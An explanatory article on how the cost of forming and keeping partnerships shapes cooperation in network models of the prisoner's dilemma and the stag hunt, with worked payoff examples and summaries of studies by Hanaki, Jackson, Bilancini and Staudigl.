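# Link-formation cost and the evolution of cooperation

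## Cooperation on networks and the kinds of cost a partnership carries

Link-formation cost is what an individual gives up, in money, time, energy or attention, to have a partnership with another individual. The idea belongs mainly to evolutionary game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how behaviours spread or die out in a population depending on how much they benefit those who adopt them. Economists and biologists also use versions of it. A partnership here means two individuals who interact repeatedly. Sociologists call it a tie, economists a link and graph theorists an edge.

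*Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* (Takács, Gross and colleagues, 2021) defines cooperation as an act that costs one individual *c* and gives another a larger benefit *b*. Two individuals who help each other both gain, but each would gain more by taking help without giving any, and if everyone does that, no one gets help. Most early work on this problem took each individual's partners as given and studied only how they treated each other. When individuals also choose their partners, the cost of a partnership affects who ends up with whom, and it can protect cooperators from defectors or leave them worse off.

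### The prisoner's dilemma

The usual model of the puzzle is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A player who defects on a cooperator gets T, the temptation payoff, and the cooperator gets S, the "sucker's payoff". Two cooperators get R each, and two defectors get P each. The game is a dilemma when T > R > P > S, though some models simplify by setting P equal to S. Hanaki, Peterhansl and colleagues (2007), in *Cooperation in Evolving Social Networks*, add the condition 2R > T + S, which means that two cooperators earn more in total than any other pair. The payoffs below come from the range they used, and each cell gives the left-hand player's payoff.

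| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | R = 1.0 | S = 0 |
| **Player defects** | T = 1.4 | P = 0.1 |

Defection earns 1.4 instead of 1.0 against a cooperator, and 0.1 instead of 0 against a defector. Defection therefore earns more whatever the partner does, but two defectors each earn a tenth of what two cooperators each earn.

In a group of five cooperators and five defectors where everyone plays everyone else, a cooperator meets four cooperators and five defectors and earns 4.0, while a defector meets five cooperators and four defectors and earns 7.4. Defectors earn more whatever the proportions, because any cooperator and any defector face the same eight other players, the defector earns more from each of them, and when the two meet each other the defector gets 1.4 and the cooperator gets zero. If the behaviour that earns more spreads, cooperators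 disappear and everyone earns 0.9, compared with the 9.0 each that ten cooperators would earn. In a population like this, called "well-mixed" because everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome from which no player gains by changing course alone (*Topological traps in evolutionary games*, 2026).

### Networks, imitation and assortment

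Real populations are rarely well-mixed, because people deal mostly with a few others they know. A network represents these dealings as ties between individuals, and an individual's degree is its number of ties. In a sparse network, each individual has ties to only a small part of the population. A hub is an individual with far more ties than most.

Models also need a rule for how players change their behaviour, usually imitation. In the model of Hanaki and colleagues, players add up their earnings from all their ties, compare the total with what their partners earned, and occasionally copy whoever earned the most, themselves included. They do the opposite 0.5% of the time, by error. *Phase transitions in the Prisoner's Dilemma game on the Barabási-Albert graph* (2025) uses a looser version, in which a player compares itself with one neighbour at a time and copies it partly by chance. In both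 models, players don't work out an optimal strategy or think ahead. Copying success is a reasonable picture of how fashions and business practices spread, and a rough stand-in for natural selection.

The Hanaki model also assumes that players behave the same way towards all their partners. A cooperator with one partner who defects cannot defect against that partner alone, so its only way to respond to that partner alone is to end the partnership.

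Under imitation, cooperators survive only if they earn enough to be worth copying, and for that they need assortment: cooperators must have ties to other cooperators more often than chance would give. How much more often is a matter of simple algebra. Suppose cooperators and defectors have the same degree. Let *p* be the share of a cooperator's partners who cooperate, and *q* the share of a defector's partners who do. Per tie, a cooperator earns on average

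*p*R + (1 − *p*)S = *p*

and a defector earns

*q*T + (1 − *q*)P = 0.1 + 1.3*q*.

Cooperators earn more than defectors only if *p* is greater than 0.1 + 1.3*q*. With no assortment, *p* equals *q* and no value of *p* satisfies the condition, which matches the well-mixed result. If a quarter of a defector's partners cooperate, cooperators need more than 42.5% of their own partners to cooperate. If half do, cooperators need more than 75%. If more than about 69% of a defector's partners cooperate, the defector earns more than even a cooperator whose partners all cooperate. Cooperators therefore need to find each other, and something also has to keep defectors away from them.

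These are averages, but players imitate those they can see. A single prosperous defector can therefore win over the cooperators around it even where cooperators do better in the population as a whole. Differences in degree complicate this further. Players compare total earnings, so one with a mediocre payoff from each of twenty ties looks more successful than one with a good payoff from each of three.

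Assortment can arise on a fixed network because copying makes neighbours resemble each other, so cooperators tend to cluster. A modeller can also build it in directly, as in *Mean-field imitation dynamics on fast assortative networks* (2026), where ties grow stronger between individuals who are more cooperative. It can also result from individuals' choice of partners, which the cost of a tie affects.

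### Choosing partners

Most models of partner choice rest on two rules: a tie forms only if both sides accept it (mutual consent), and either side can end it alone (unilateral severance). *A Strategic Model of Social and Economic Networks* (Jackson and Wolinsky, 1996) built both rules into a definition of stability that economists still use. A network is "pairwise stable" if nobody would gain by dropping one of their ties, and no two unconnected individuals could add a tie that made one of them better off and the other no worse off. *The Stability and Efficiency of Economic and Social Networks* (Jackson, 2001) gives friendship, marriage and alliances as examples of relationships that require mutual consent, and contrasts them with advertising and links to web sites, which need only one willing party.

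The two rules change the prisoner's dilemma considerably. A defector gains most from a cooperating partner, but that partner receives S and can leave. The defector also cannot force a new partnership on someone who knows it defects. Two cooperators have good reason to stay together. Over time, this sorting should raise *p* and lower *q* without anyone intending it.

Being able to refuse or leave partners may not be enough to sustain cooperation. Refusing a partner is useful only to someone who can tell a defector from a cooperator in advance. Leaving hurts a defector only if the defector has trouble replacing the lost partner, and Hanaki and colleagues point out that an excluded player can often escape the punishment by finding somebody else. How picky individuals are depends on the marginal cost of a tie, which is the rise in an individual's total cost when it adds one. Individuals in these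 models weigh this cost against what they expect the tie to bring. They also compare the tie with their outside option, which is what they would get from having no tie in its place. Most models set the outside option at zero.

### What a tie costs

"Cost" covers several different things in this literature, and a model's description does not always make clear which one its author has in mind.

| Cost | Who pays | When | Does the cost per tie rise with degree? |
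|---|---|---|---|
| Maintaining a tie | Usually both partners, each paying their own share | Every period, for as long as the tie lasts | Constant in some models, rising in others |
| Forming a tie | Both partners, or only the one who proposes | Once, at the start | Constant in the simplest case; the bill follows the number of new ties |
| Finding or learning about a partner | The one who is looking | Before the tie exists, and even if none follows | Usually not; the bill follows the number of candidates |

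Theorists have specified the maintenance cost most explicitly. Jackson and Wolinsky give each side of a tie its own cost, so a partnership can cost one partner more than the other. *Phase transitions in the Prisoner's Dilemma game on the Barabási-Albert graph* uses a single cost for both connected players. Hanaki and colleagues instead give an individual with *k* ties a total cost of *ck*^α each period, where *c* sets the overall level of cost and α, which is at least 1, sets how fast the cost rises with the number of ties. When α is 1, every tie adds the same cost. When *c* is 0.05 and α is 2, the first tie adds 0.05, the second adds 0.15 and the tenth adds 0.95. They rejected values of α below 1 because each new tie would then cost less than the one before, which they found implausible.

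A maintenance cost can take the form of lost time. In the co-author model that Jackson describes, joint projects carry no explicit charge, but the more projects a researcher has, the less time each one gets. Two researchers who work only with each other get a payoff of 3 each. If one of them starts a second project with a newcomer who has no other work, that researcher's payoff rises to 4 and the original partner's falls to 2. Part of the cost of the new tie falls on the original partner, who had no say in it, and a simple charge per tie doesn't capture this effect.

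Grooming in monkeys and apes is the standard animal example. *Structure and function in human and primate social networks* (Dunbar, 2020) reports that it takes up as much as a fifth of the day in some species. An animal can properly groom only one partner at a time. Grooming releases endorphins, the body's own opioids, which have a half-life of around two and a half hours, so animals must groom repeatedly to maintain the bond. This makes grooming a maintenance cost in the strict sense. A fifth of the day is the top of the range across species, and typical figures are lower. *Social contact behaviors are associated with infection status for Trichuris sp*, a field study of 55 wild vervet monkeys in South Africa, found that they spent an average of 5% of observed time grooming others, though one animal spent 29%.

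The animal that does the grooming bears the cost. *Whom to Groom and for What?*, a study of Barbary macaques, lists this cost as time lost from looking for food, watching for danger or finding a mate. The other animal gets the benefit, so the two share the cost evenly only if they take turns. The cost presumably rises with degree at some point, since the day is limited and every additional partner takes time that is more urgently needed for feeding and rest.

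Human friendships need upkeep as well. Dunbar (2025), in *Why friendship and loneliness affect our health*, puts the minimum contact that keeps a relationship stable at once a week for a person's five closest friends and relations, once a month for the circle of about 15, and once a year for the full circle of about 150. With less contact, closeness drops measurably within a few months. Dunbar estimated in an earlier review that about 40% of people's social effort goes to the closest five and another 20% to the next ten, or about 8% and 2% per person. Most models simplify this, at least for friendship, by giving every tie the same cost or the same cost schedule.

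Making a friend carries a different kind of cost, a formation cost, which the two people bear once and do not recover if the friendship ends. Jeffrey Hall, a communication researcher, estimated that it takes roughly 50 hours together to turn an acquaintance into a casual friend, 90 hours to reach the stage of "friend" and more than 200 to become close, as the University of Kansas reported in *How to make friends?* (2018). He surveyed 355 adults who had recently moved and were looking for friends, then followed 112 first-year students through their first weeks at the university. The figures depend on people's own accounts of their time. They also overstate the cost in one respect, since hours spent joking around and playing video games are presumably part of what people want from a friend. Still, 200 hours is 40 weeks at five hours a week, and someone who moves to another city has to start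 again.

The first cost of a partnership is the work of finding a candidate and learning what they are like. Hanaki and colleagues treat this information as something a player either has or lacks. In their model, two players with a partner in common learn each other's latest move from that partner at no cost. Players without a shared partner learn nothing about each other and rely on trust, a running estimate of how likely other people are to cooperate. Outside a simulation, information usually takes some effort to get. As Takács and colleagues describe, reputations are often not public and travel by gossip, which can be mistaken or deliberately false, so a careful individual has to ask more than one source. The searcher bears that cost whether or not a tie forms. The cost per candidate may be lower for someone with many ties, who has more acquaintances to ask. A cooperator who skips the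 search risks partnering with a defector and getting the payoff S until the tie ends.

The cost of forming a tie is easily confused with the cost of maintaining one. Omnia, a University of Pennsylvania publication, explained a model by the biologist Erol Akçay with two examples of what "making" a social link can cost: the time primates spend grooming one another, and the effort of remembering to send distant relatives a holiday gift. Both examples describe maintaining a tie that already exists. A maintenance cost of 0.1 per tie per period takes ten times as much from an individual with ten ties as from an individual with one, even if neither changes partners. A formation cost of 0.1 per new tie affects only individuals who form new ties, and takes the most from those who change partners most often.

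## Why free ties make almost every partner acceptable

A player who is offered a new partner compares the benefit of the partnership with its added cost. If ties are free, the player gains from any partnership with a positive benefit and loses nothing by accepting one with zero benefit. Players in models with free ties therefore tend to accept nearly anyone. This conclusion depends on several assumptions, and changing some of them reverses it.

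### The rules for accepting and ending a tie

In the model of Hanaki and colleagues, where *k* ties cost a player γ(*k*) = *ck*^α per period, a player with *k* ties accepts another one if

expected payoff from the new partner > γ(*k* + 1) − γ(*k*).

The right-hand side is the marginal cost of the tie. Each player makes this calculation using its own number of ties, and both must accept.

The rule for ending a tie matches it. A player with *k* ties cuts one of them if

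γ(*k*) − γ(*k* − 1) > payoff from that partner.

Here the left-hand side is what the player saves by having one fewer tie. The player picks one partner at random and applies the rule to that partner, rather than comparing all its partners and dropping the worst. A cooperator with ten partners, one of whom defects, therefore has a one-in-ten chance of picking the defector at each attempt. Under both rules, players assume that the other player will keep behaving as it does now, and they consider only one period's payoff.

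A player who knows a candidate's latest move can read the expected payoff from the payoff table. With a stranger, the player relies on its trust, τ, a number between 0 and 1. A cooperator then expects τR + (1 − τ)S and a defector expects τT + (1 − τ)P. With R = 1, S = 0, P = 0.1 and T = 1.4, the cooperator expects τ and the defector expects 0.1 + 1.3τ, so a defector expects more from a stranger than an equally trusting cooperator does.

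Each period, a player updates its trust to a weighted average of its old trust and the share of cooperators among its recent contacts. In what Hanaki and colleagues call the "open" condition, those contacts include all of the player's partners. In the "suspicious" condition, they include only strangers the player has just started dealing with. If old trust and the share of cooperators have equal weight, a suspicious player with a trust of 0.6 who takes on one stranger, who defects, ends up with a trust of 0.3.

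### How many partners a player accepts

Hanaki and colleagues illustrate their results with two cost schedules for an agent with *k* ties, 0.05*k*² and 0.025*k*^1.75. Under 0.05*k*², a cooperator accepts known cooperators until it has ten ties, because an eleventh would add 1.05 to its costs and a cooperating partner gives it only 1. A defector gets 0.1 from another defector, which covers the cost of a first tie but not of a second.

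Under 0.025*k*^1.75, costs rise much more slowly. The 65th tie adds just under 1 to the cost and the 66th just over 1, so the cooperator's limit is 65. The table gives the largest number of ties that a player will build with each kind of partner.

| Who is choosing, and whom | Cost 0.05*k*² | Cost 0.025*k*^1.75 | Free ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator choosing a known cooperator | 10 | 65 | No limit |
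| Cooperator choosing a stranger, trust 0.5 | 5 | 26 | No limit |
| Cooperator choosing a known defector | 0 | 0 | Indifferent |
| Defector choosing a known cooperator | 14 | 102 | No limit |
| Defector choosing a stranger, trust 0.5 | 7 | 44 | No limit |
| Defector choosing a known defector | 1 | 3 | No limit |

The figures for a defector choosing a known cooperator reflect only the defector's preference, because a cooperator that recognizes the defector will refuse the tie if ties have any cost.

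When ties are free, a cooperator accepts any stranger as long as its trust in strangers is above zero. Bad experiences can halve that trust repeatedly but never bring it to zero, so a cooperator whose last ten new partners all defected still accepts the eleventh. When *k* ties cost 0.05*k*², by contrast, a fall in trust from 0.6 to 0.3 cuts the number of ties a cooperator will build up with strangers from six to three.

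A steep price has the opposite effect. In a laboratory experiment played for real money, Sohn, Choi and Ahn (2011), in *Core-periphery Segregation in Evolving Prisoner's Dilemma Networks*, charged participants 4.4(*k* − 1)² points per round for *k* ties, or 8.8(*k* − 1)² in a more expensive version. Mutual cooperation paid 75 points, mutual defection paid 25, and a cooperator with a defecting partner got nothing. With the cheaper ties, a participant earns the most from ten ties if all of them are mutually cooperative, and from four if all of them end in mutual defection. With the more expensive ties, the numbers are five and two.

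These are upper limits, and a cautious player would stop well before reaching them. In the cheaper version, the tenth tie adds 74.8 points to the total cost. The player gains 0.2 points if the partner cooperates and loses 74.8 if the partner defects, so a cooperator would have to be more than 99.7% sure that the tenth partner will cooperate to accept. Six cooperating partners already bring in 340 points a round after costs, compared with 394 for ten, and Sohn and colleagues give this as the reason people seldom built up ten ties.

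### Free ties remove the motive to cut

When ties are free, a cooperator also keeps a partner who turns out to defect. A cooperator cuts a tie only if the saving, *c*, is greater than the payoff from the tie. With a defector, that payoff is S, which is zero, and *c* is also zero.

A cooperator can easily end up tied to a defector. It may have accepted the defector when the two were strangers, or accepted a cooperator that later switched to defection. The cooperator can still cut the tie unilaterally, but it has no reason to.

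With these payoffs, a cooperator gradually becomes less selective about strangers as the cost of a tie falls, but it keeps its motive to exclude defectors until the cost reaches zero. If each tie costs 0.001, the cooperator accepts any stranger it thinks has more than a 0.1% chance of cooperating, which in practice is almost everyone. It still wants to cut any partner who defects, because that tie costs something and brings nothing. With hundreds of such ties, though, it may take a long time to pick the right one to cut.

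### The argument and its premises

The general argument for accepting everyone when ties are free has four premises:

1. No interaction pays less than the outside option, which is zero.
2. A player's total payoff is the sum of the payoffs from its ties, so a new tie leaves the others as they were.
3. There is no limit on how many ties a player can have.
4. The player ignores any later effects of the tie.

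If all four hold and the tie costs nothing, then accepting it cannot lower the player's payoff.

This conclusion means that a free tie is never harmful, but not that it is always beneficial. Two cooperators both gain from a tie, and with P = 0.1 so do two defectors. When a cooperator meets a known defector, the defector gains 1.4 and the cooperator gains nothing, so whether the cooperator accepts the tie depends on how the modeller treats indifference.

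In the model of Hanaki and colleagues, agents change a tie only if they strictly gain. When ties are free, a cooperator is indifferent to a tie with a known defector, so it neither accepts a new one nor cuts an existing one. The network therefore depends partly on who happened to meet before they knew each other's behaviour. Under Jackson and Wolinsky's pairwise stability, one side's indifference does not block a tie, so any unconnected cooperator and defector would form one. The only stable network is then the complete network, in which everyone has a tie to everyone else.

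The difference matters because a complete network is a well-mixed population, where defectors always earn more than cooperators. The rule for breaking a tie in preferences can decide whether cooperators keep even the limited protection of refusing partners they know to be defectors.

### When a bad partner is worse than none

The argument's weakest assumption is that no interaction has a negative payoff. In the payoffs above, S is zero, so a cooperator whose partner defects is no worse off than if it had no partner. This is often unrealistic. For example, a monkey that grooms a partner who never grooms it back loses the time it spent grooming.

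The simplest model of this kind is the donation game, in which a cooperator pays a cost to give its partner a larger benefit and a defector does nothing. If helping costs 1 and gives the partner 3, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 0 each, and a cooperator paired with a defector gets −1 while the defector gets 3. In this game, cutting ties with a defector saves the cooperator 1 per period even if ties are free. The cooperator also remains selective about strangers. With trust τ, it expects 2τ − (1 − τ), or 3τ − 1, from a stranger, so it accepts one only if τ is above one third.

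If every payoff rises by 1, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and in a mixed pair the cooperator gets 0 and the defector 4. When everyone has the same fixed number of partners, this change doesn't matter, because defecting has the same advantage over cooperating as before. But when players choose their partners, it removes the cooperator's reason to refuse anyone. Wang, Suri and Watts (2012) make the general point in *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating* that only relative payoffs matter on a static network, while the absolute payoff from a tie matters when players can choose their partners.

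Whether a tie is free depends partly on how the payoffs are defined. If each tie in the second game costs 1 per period, subtracting that cost from the payoffs gives the donation game. A free tie in a game where S is −1 is therefore equivalent to a tie that costs 1 in a game where S is 0. A claim that free ties make everyone acceptable is hard to interpret without knowing what the model assumes about S.

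Yim (2023), in *The effect of networks on cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, analyzes the case where S is negative and all players know each other's past moves. Cooperators then refuse ties with defectors even when ties are free, so in a stable network cooperators have ties only to cooperators and defectors only to defectors. Each group forms ties as long as its own payoff, R or P, covers the cost of a tie.

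However, separation doesn't guarantee that anyone cooperates. When Yim also lets players choose how to behave, and the game has a known last round, everyone defects. Nobody has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so nobody has one in the round before it, and so on back to the start. The defectors all form ties with one another if P covers the cost of a tie, and otherwise form none.

Wang and colleagues derived the same two predictions from theory for their experiment, in which ties were free. Defectors would form as many ties as they could when mutual defection earned each player 1 point, and delete as many as they could when each player lost 1 point. Players cooperated far more than the theory predicted, but the calculation shows that P matters as well as S, because free ties make defectors acceptable to other defectors only if mutual defection is better than having no tie.

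### When one tie affects another

The argument also assumes that a new tie adds its own payoff without changing the payoffs from other ties. That assumption fails in the co-author model Jackson describes, where each new project takes time from the others. A partner who contributes nothing would still take up some of that time, so a researcher would have reason to refuse the tie even though it is nominally free.

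Payoffs can depart from simple addition without making players choosier. In Jackson and Wolinsky's "connections model", people benefit from communicating with those they have ties to and, to a lesser extent, with friends of friends. A direct tie is worth δ, a number between 0 and 1, and a connection through one intermediary is worth δ². Someone already connected to a person through a mutual friend therefore still gains δ − δ² from a direct tie. If δ is 0.5, the gain is 0.25, half of what the tie would be worth to someone with no other connection to that person.

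Existing ties make the new tie worth less, but it is still worth something. Jackson and Wolinsky prove that the complete network is the only stable one whenever a tie costs less than δ − δ², which is always true of free ties. Players will therefore accept everyone even if payoffs don't add up exactly, as long as a new tie never takes more from a player's existing partnerships than it brings. This model has no defectors, so it supports only the part of the argument about the number of ties.

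Whether a cooperator loses anything by accepting a defector also depends on how the model defines the cost of cooperating. In the donation game, a cooperator gives up some payoff for each partner it helps. If it instead gives up a fixed amount, however many partners benefit, an additional defector doesn't lower its payoff. For example, an open-source programmer who has already written a piece of software loses little when one more person uses it without contributing. The programmer has no reason to turn users away, even though writing it took a lot of work.

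### A cap on ties as a hidden price

Bilancini and Boncinelli (2009), in *The co-evolution of cooperation and defection under local interaction*, use this kind of payoff. Each player gets a benefit *b* from every cooperating neighbour, and cooperating has a single cost *l*, however many neighbours the cooperator has. Forming and cutting ties is free. The only restriction is a maximum of *m* ties per player, because time to spend with other people is limited.

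In each period, one randomly chosen player reconsiders whether to cooperate. Each player then has probability *p* of getting a chance to cut each of its ties. Players with fewer than *m* ties can ask for new partners, and the model randomly matches those who ask. Players know how their current neighbours behave but nothing about anyone else, and they think only about the next payoff.

When ties are free, a player with an empty place always asks for a partner. The player gets *b* if the new partner cooperates and zero if the new partner defects, and an empty place also yields zero. Asking is therefore never worse than not asking and sometimes better, which game theorists call weak dominance. This holds for both cooperators and defectors.

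Without a cap, the same reasoning would leave a cooperator with no motive to cut a defecting neighbour, since that neighbour does not reduce its payoff. A cap provides a motive, because a defector who brings zero occupies a place that a cooperator might fill. Bilancini and Boncinelli calculate that their players expect a quarter of those looking for partners to be cooperators, because ties between two cooperators never break and so release nobody. A free place is therefore worth *b*/4 to a player, who gives up that amount by keeping a defector.

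Economists call this an opportunity cost. Though nobody pays a fee, the cap has much the same effect as a charge of *b*/4 on every occupied place. Cooperators and defectors alike therefore keep neighbours who cooperate, since each brings *b*, and drop neighbours who defect, since they bring nothing.

A cap on partners differs from an ordinary link cost in two ways. First, it has no effect until a player's places are full, so it gives players a reason to drop bad partners but no reason to be careful about strangers when they have room. Second, the hidden cost of keeping a partner depends on who else is available. If everyone looking for a partner defects, a free place is worth nothing, and a well-informed cooperator would have no reason to drop its defecting partners. The players in this model never reach that conclusion because they always assume the same share of cooperators among strangers,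 whatever they have experienced. They therefore stay willing to drop defectors in cases where players who learn might not.

The threat of losing neighbours can make cooperation worthwhile. Bilancini and Boncinelli show that a player cooperates if the number of its cooperating neighbours is greater than

*l*/(*pb*) + *m*/4.

Suppose *m* is 7 and both *b* and *l* are 1. If neighbours get a chance to cut each tie 60% of the time, the threshold is about 3.4, so a player with four cooperating neighbours cooperates. If they get the chance 30% of the time, a player needs six cooperating neighbours. At 10%, the threshold is above 11, which is more than the cap, so nobody cooperates. A player with many cooperating neighbours has more to lose by defecting, but only if those neighbours are likely to get a chance to cut their ties.

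The model always settles eventually into a state where everyone cooperates, everyone defects, or groups of each exist side by side. In any final state with cooperators, at least three quarters of their ties are to other cooperators. In simulations with 30 players and a cap of seven ties each, cooperators and defectors survived together more often when players could cut ties more often. Bilancini and Boncinelli suggest that cutting ties protects groups of cooperators but also isolates them, which prevents cooperation from spreading to everyone else.

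A limit on how many ties players can change at a time can give them a reason to keep a useless partner, the opposite effect of a limit on the number of partners. Wang and colleagues let players link to everyone else in their group, but most versions of their experiment limited these changes, and cutting a tie and proposing one each counted as a change. With the original payoffs, a cooperator lost 1 point per round from a defecting partner and gained 4 from a cooperating one, so a cooperator who could do either gained more by adding a cooperator than by cutting a defector. When Wang and colleagues raised the loss to 5 points, cutting became the better use of a change, and players did cut more often.

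### What the chooser leaves out

The remaining premise is that a player ignores what happens later. Sohn and colleagues point out that someone in a repeated game might accept a loss now to build cooperative partnerships quickly. A cooperator who thinks ahead might instead refuse a free tie because of what a defector could do with it. Players who follow the rules of Hanaki and colleagues do neither.

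Accepting a defector can have large consequences, because the defector's payoff affects who gets copied. Under the same payoffs from Hanaki and colleagues, with T = 1.4 and free ties, suppose Anna is a cooperator with five cooperating partners and earns 5 per period. Ben is a defector who also has five cooperating partners, none of them Anna's, and earns 7. When the two meet, Anna accepts the tie because she has some trust in strangers, and Ben accepts because he would gain from any partner.

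The new tie raises Ben's earnings to 8.4 and leaves Anna's at 5, so she has no motive to cut it. But she can now see what Ben earns, and under the imitation rule she copies the most successful player she can see. If none of her other partners earns more than 8.4, she will switch to defection when she next revises her behaviour.

After the switch, Anna gets 1.4 from each of her five old partners and 0.1 from Ben, for a total of 7.1. Ben's earnings fall back to 7.1. Each of Anna's old partners loses the 1 point per period it used to get from her. Compared with before Anna and Ben met, Anna has gained 2.1, Ben has gained 0.1 and the five partners have lost 5 in total, so the group is worse off by 2.8 per period.

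None of the five had any say in whether Anna accepted Ben. They could leave her, but keeping a free tie to a defector doesn't lower their payoff, so under the severance rule they stay. They also see that she earns 7.1, and any of them who earns less and sees nobody doing better will copy her. If all five do, Anna has six defecting partners and earns 0.6.

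## Costs that only cooperative partnerships can repay

After Anna began to defect, her five partners kept their ties to her because dropping her would have saved them nothing. A maintenance cost would give them a reason to leave. In the simplest case, both partners pay the same amount for a tie each period, however many other ties they have. Whether the tie is worth keeping depends on how the cost compares with P, the payoff from mutual defection, and R, the payoff from mutual cooperation. The table shows what each partner has left after paying, with T = 1.4, R = 1, P = 0.1 and S = 0 as before.

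| Cost per tie | Two cooperators, each | Two defectors, each | Cooperator with a defector | Defector with a cooperator | Ties that last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 1.35 | Between two cooperators or two defectors |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.5 | 0.9 | Between two cooperators |
| 1.2 | −0.2 | −1.1 | −1.2 | 0.2 | None |

When a link costs less than 0.1, even two defectors gain from forming one. Between 0.1 and 1, both partners gain only if both cooperate. Above 1, even two cooperators would lose, so everyone ends up alone. A defector would still gain from a link with a cooperator at any cost below 1.4, but the cooperator would lose and therefore refuse it.

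When costs rise with degree, as in the model of Hanaki and colleagues, a player moves through these bands as it adds ties. Under their schedule of 0.05*k*², the first tie falls in the lowest band, the next nine in the middle one, and the eleventh is prohibitive.

The cost also determines which networks are pairwise stable in Jackson and Wolinsky's sense, meaning that no player wants to drop a tie and no pair wants to add one. In the first example, the five cooperators earn 4.0 each and the five defectors 7.4 each when ties are free and everyone is connected. At a cost of 0.05, the network splits into a group of cooperators, who earn 3.8 each, and a group of defectors, who earn 0.2 each. At 0.5, the cooperators earn 2.0 each, while the defectors have no ties and earn nothing. At 1.2, nobody has any ties.

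Once a very small cost has separated cooperators from defectors, a higher cost only lowers those cooperators' payoffs. A cost in the middle range also makes links between defectors unprofitable, so defectors can no longer fall back on them.

### Why cheating still pays in the middle band

Pairwise stability holds each player's behaviour fixed, so it shows that a group of cooperators would keep their ties to one another, but not that they would keep cooperating.

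Suppose ties cost 0.5 and a cooperator has four cooperating partners, so that it earns 2.0 per period. If it starts to defect, it earns 3.6 until a partner leaves. The gain is T − R, or 0.4 per tie, and doesn't depend on the cost of the tie because the player incurs that cost either way. The defector earns 2.7 after one partner leaves and 1.8 after two leave, so it is worse off than it was as a cooperator only once it has lost two partners. Until then, players who copy success have a reason to copy the defector.

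A player who thinks ahead would weigh the gain of 0.4 from cheating against the loss of the partnership. A cooperative tie that costs *c* is worth 1 − *c* per period. At a cost of 0.2, a defector loses 0.8 for each period without a partner, twice what it gained by cheating. At a cost of 0.9, it loses only 0.1 per period, so it still gains overall if it finds another cooperator in fewer than four periods. Within the middle band, raising the maintenance cost therefore weakens the threat of leaving, because it makes a good partnership less valuable. A one-off cost of replacing a partner would work differently, since the defector incurs it only after losing one.

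### The stag hunt

In other partnerships, cheating a cooperative partner brings no gain. In the stag hunt, two players each choose to hunt stag or hare. Catching a stag takes both players, but either can catch a hare alone.

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Player hunts stag** | 4 | 0 |
| **Player hunts hare** | 3 | 3 |

This is a coordination game, in which each player does best by matching the other. Neither gains by switching alone if both hunt stag, because a hare is worth only 3, or if both hunt hare, because a lone stag hunter gets nothing. Hunting stag is the efficient convention, since it gives both players more. Hunting hare is "risk-dominant", meaning it does better on average against a partner who is equally likely to do either, earning 3 compared with 2 for stag. Stag is the better choice only if the partner is more than 75% likely to hunt stag.

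A population playing the stag hunt needs some way to reach the efficient convention, but self-interest then keeps it there. The prisoner's dilemma has no such cooperative equilibrium, because a cooperator with a cooperating partner can always raise its payoff from 1 to 1.4 by defecting.

Goyal and Vega-Redondo (2005), in *Network formation and social coordination*, studied players who choose both their ties and their behaviour in a coordination game. A player can form a tie without the other's permission and bears its whole cost, but both earn from the game. They found that the population settles on the risk-dominant convention if the cost is below a threshold and on the efficient convention if the cost is above it.

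The size of the threshold depends partly on who earns from a tie. Staudigl and Weidenholzer (2010), in *Constrained Interactions and Social Coordination*, changed this one feature of the model, so that only the player who pays for a tie earns from it. Following someone on Twitter is their example in a later version of the paper (2014). The overall pattern stays the same, though the thresholds differ in size from those in the original. In their variant, the threshold is

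(payoff to a safe player from a safe partner) + (payoff to a safe player from an efficient partner) − (payoff to each of two efficient players).

For the stag hunt, that is 3 + 3 − 4 = 2.

This number can be explained with an example of 101 players. Each player occasionally gets a chance to change its behaviour and all its ties at once, and picks the combination that would have earned the most in the previous period. As long as ties cost less than 3, a hare hunter sets up ties to all 100 others, because it earns 3 from each of them. If ties cost anything, a stag hunter sets up ties only to other stag hunters.

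| Cost per tie | Hare hunter's total | Stag hunter's gain per stag-hunting partner | Stag hunters needed among the other 100 before stag pays more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 4 | 76 |
| 1 | 200 | 3 | 67 |
| 2 | 100 | 2 | 51 |
| 2.5 | 50 | 1.5 | 34 |
| 3.5 | 0, with no ties | 0.5 | 1 |

Players also make occasional random mistakes, which can tip the population from one convention to the other. When ties are free, it takes about 75 simultaneous mistakes to move everyone from hare to stag and only about 25 to move them back, so over a long time the population nearly always hunts hare. When a tie costs 2.5, it takes about 34 to move everyone to stag and about 67 to move them back, so the population nearly always hunts stag. Hunting hare has the advantage of earning something from every partner, but that advantage shrinks and eventually disappears as the cost of a tie rises.

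At a cost of 3.5, a tie between two stag hunters earns the player who pays for it a net 0.5, while a hare hunter would lose 0.5 on any tie. The same holds if each partner pays 3.5, so only stag pairs are worth keeping. Everyone could still end up hunting hare alone, since nobody has a stag hunter to join, but Staudigl and Weidenholzer point out that a single mistake is enough to upset this. If one player tries hunting stag, the next to reconsider gains by joining that player.

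Higher costs do not necessarily make these players better off. At a cost of 2.5, they hunt stag and keep 1.5 from each tie they pay for. With free ties, they would hunt hare and keep 3. Hunting stag is better than hunting hare at the same cost, but in this game the cost needed to reach the stag convention exceeds the gain from it.

In a prisoner's dilemma, a high link cost would not make players cooperate if they choose the best reply to what others did last, because that reply is always to defect. Where only cooperative ties can repay the cost, these players would all defect, find that their ties no longer repaid it, and drop them.

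### When both sides must agree

Jackson and Watts obtained a different result in *On the Formation of Interaction Networks in Social Coordination Games* (working paper 2001, journal article 2002). In their model, a tie needs mutual consent, both partners bear its cost, and either can end it. Each period, one randomly chosen pair can add or cut the tie between them, and then one randomly chosen player can change its behaviour. Players occasionally make mistakes in both kinds of choice. Jackson and Watts look for "stochastically stable" outcomes, those in which the population still spends a noticeable share of its time when mistakes become extremely rare.

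The right-hand column below shows the results of applying their conditions to the stag hunt with more than five players. The middle column shows the results for one-sided ties from Staudigl and Weidenholzer's variant.

| Cost per tie | One-sided ties | Ties by mutual consent |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0, below 2 | Everyone hunts hare | Everyone hunts hare, or everyone hunts stag |
| Between 2 and 3 | Everyone hunts stag | Everyone hunts hare, or everyone hunts stag |
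| Between 3 and 4 | Everyone hunts stag | Everyone hunts stag |
| Above 4 | No ties | No ties |

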